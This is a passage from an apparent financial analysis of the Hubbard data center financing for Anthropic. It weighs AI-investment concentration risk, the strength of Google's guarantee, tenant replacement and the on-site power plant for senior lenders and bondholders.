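The danger is that many projects could fail for the same reason. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* points out that the expected earnings of chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and data center operators all depend on the future of AI. An investor who buys the debt of several such companies is therefore less diversified than they appear.

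If Anthropic's customers spend less than investors expected, its shares might fall and bond buyers might become wary of its landlords, including Nexus at Hubbard. Nexus might then be unable to sell its bonds, and the banks would have to keep their $14 billion loan. The banks might then lend less to other developers, who would build fewer data centers and order fewer chips. Google and Broadcom would earn less from chips just as Anthropic became more likely to need their guarantees.

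Some evidence suggests that markets can absorb such a shock. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week in November, then partly recovered. The Bank said the effects on other markets were limited, although it expected a more severe fall to spread further. It also said AI investment had supported global growth and the UK financial system had been resilient.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had already warned in September that concentrated and intertwined AI investments could lead to a correction, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. Faisal reported that the US Federal Reserve's market contacts named AI more often than any other risk.

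### How good is the reply?

Defenders of the Hubbard deal can point to real demand for computing. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and at that pace, less than two weeks of sales would cover a year of Hubbard's rent. Google's money may help Anthropic grow, but Anthropic doesn't need it to pay the rent. The charge of circularity is therefore fairly weak at Hubbard, especially since the project's cash comes mainly from banks and private lenders, not from Google.

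They can also argue that concentrating the risk in Alphabet is sound, because a lender should prefer one guarantor this strong to a dozen weaker ones. Alphabet takes in about $1.3 billion a day, nearly enough to cover a year of the senior debt payments. Paying $15 billion all at once would use less than a tenth of the cash and securities it held in June. Alphabet could also use the buildings itself, which an insurer could not.

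If Google didn't want the space, another company might. Anthropic had to compete to become the main tenant, which suggests that at least one other company was interested. A new Texas moratorium would make finished campuses scarcer and Hubbard more valuable. Even if the new tenant paid only 68% of what Anthropic would have paid, the senior lenders would still get everything they were owed. At 60%, Google would have to add only about $160 million a year.

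The site's distance from Dallas is not a serious obstacle to finding that tenant. A signal in optical fiber travels the 70 miles and back in about a thousandth of a second, a delay that hardly matters to someone using an AI model. But few companies outside computing would want four enormous data centers near a small city, so the lenders could not count on selling to another kind of buyer.

The power plant is a bigger obstacle to finding a new tenant. The tenant would have to accept the cost and reliability of that one plant, while tenants at most other data centers could buy electricity from the grid. Having its own plant makes the campus attractive when grid power is scarce, as it is now. But Anthropic is most likely to default in a slump, when other data centers would also be empty and grid connections would be easier to get.

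Nexus is designing the buildings for Google's TPUs, so they may also need expensive changes before they can hold another company's chips. This makes Google the most likely next tenant as well as the guarantor. The lenders are very well protected if Google needs the space, but otherwise they have to rely on its guarantee, up to whatever limit Google negotiated.

Google's wealth helps only with the payments it has promised to make. It has not publicly promised to finish the buildings, refinance the bridge loan or repair the power plant. Google's backing should therefore reassure senior lenders if Anthropic defaults after the campus opens, but it should be much less reassuring to anyone who buys the bonds while Nexus is still building. It should reassure HoldCo investors little in any of these cases.
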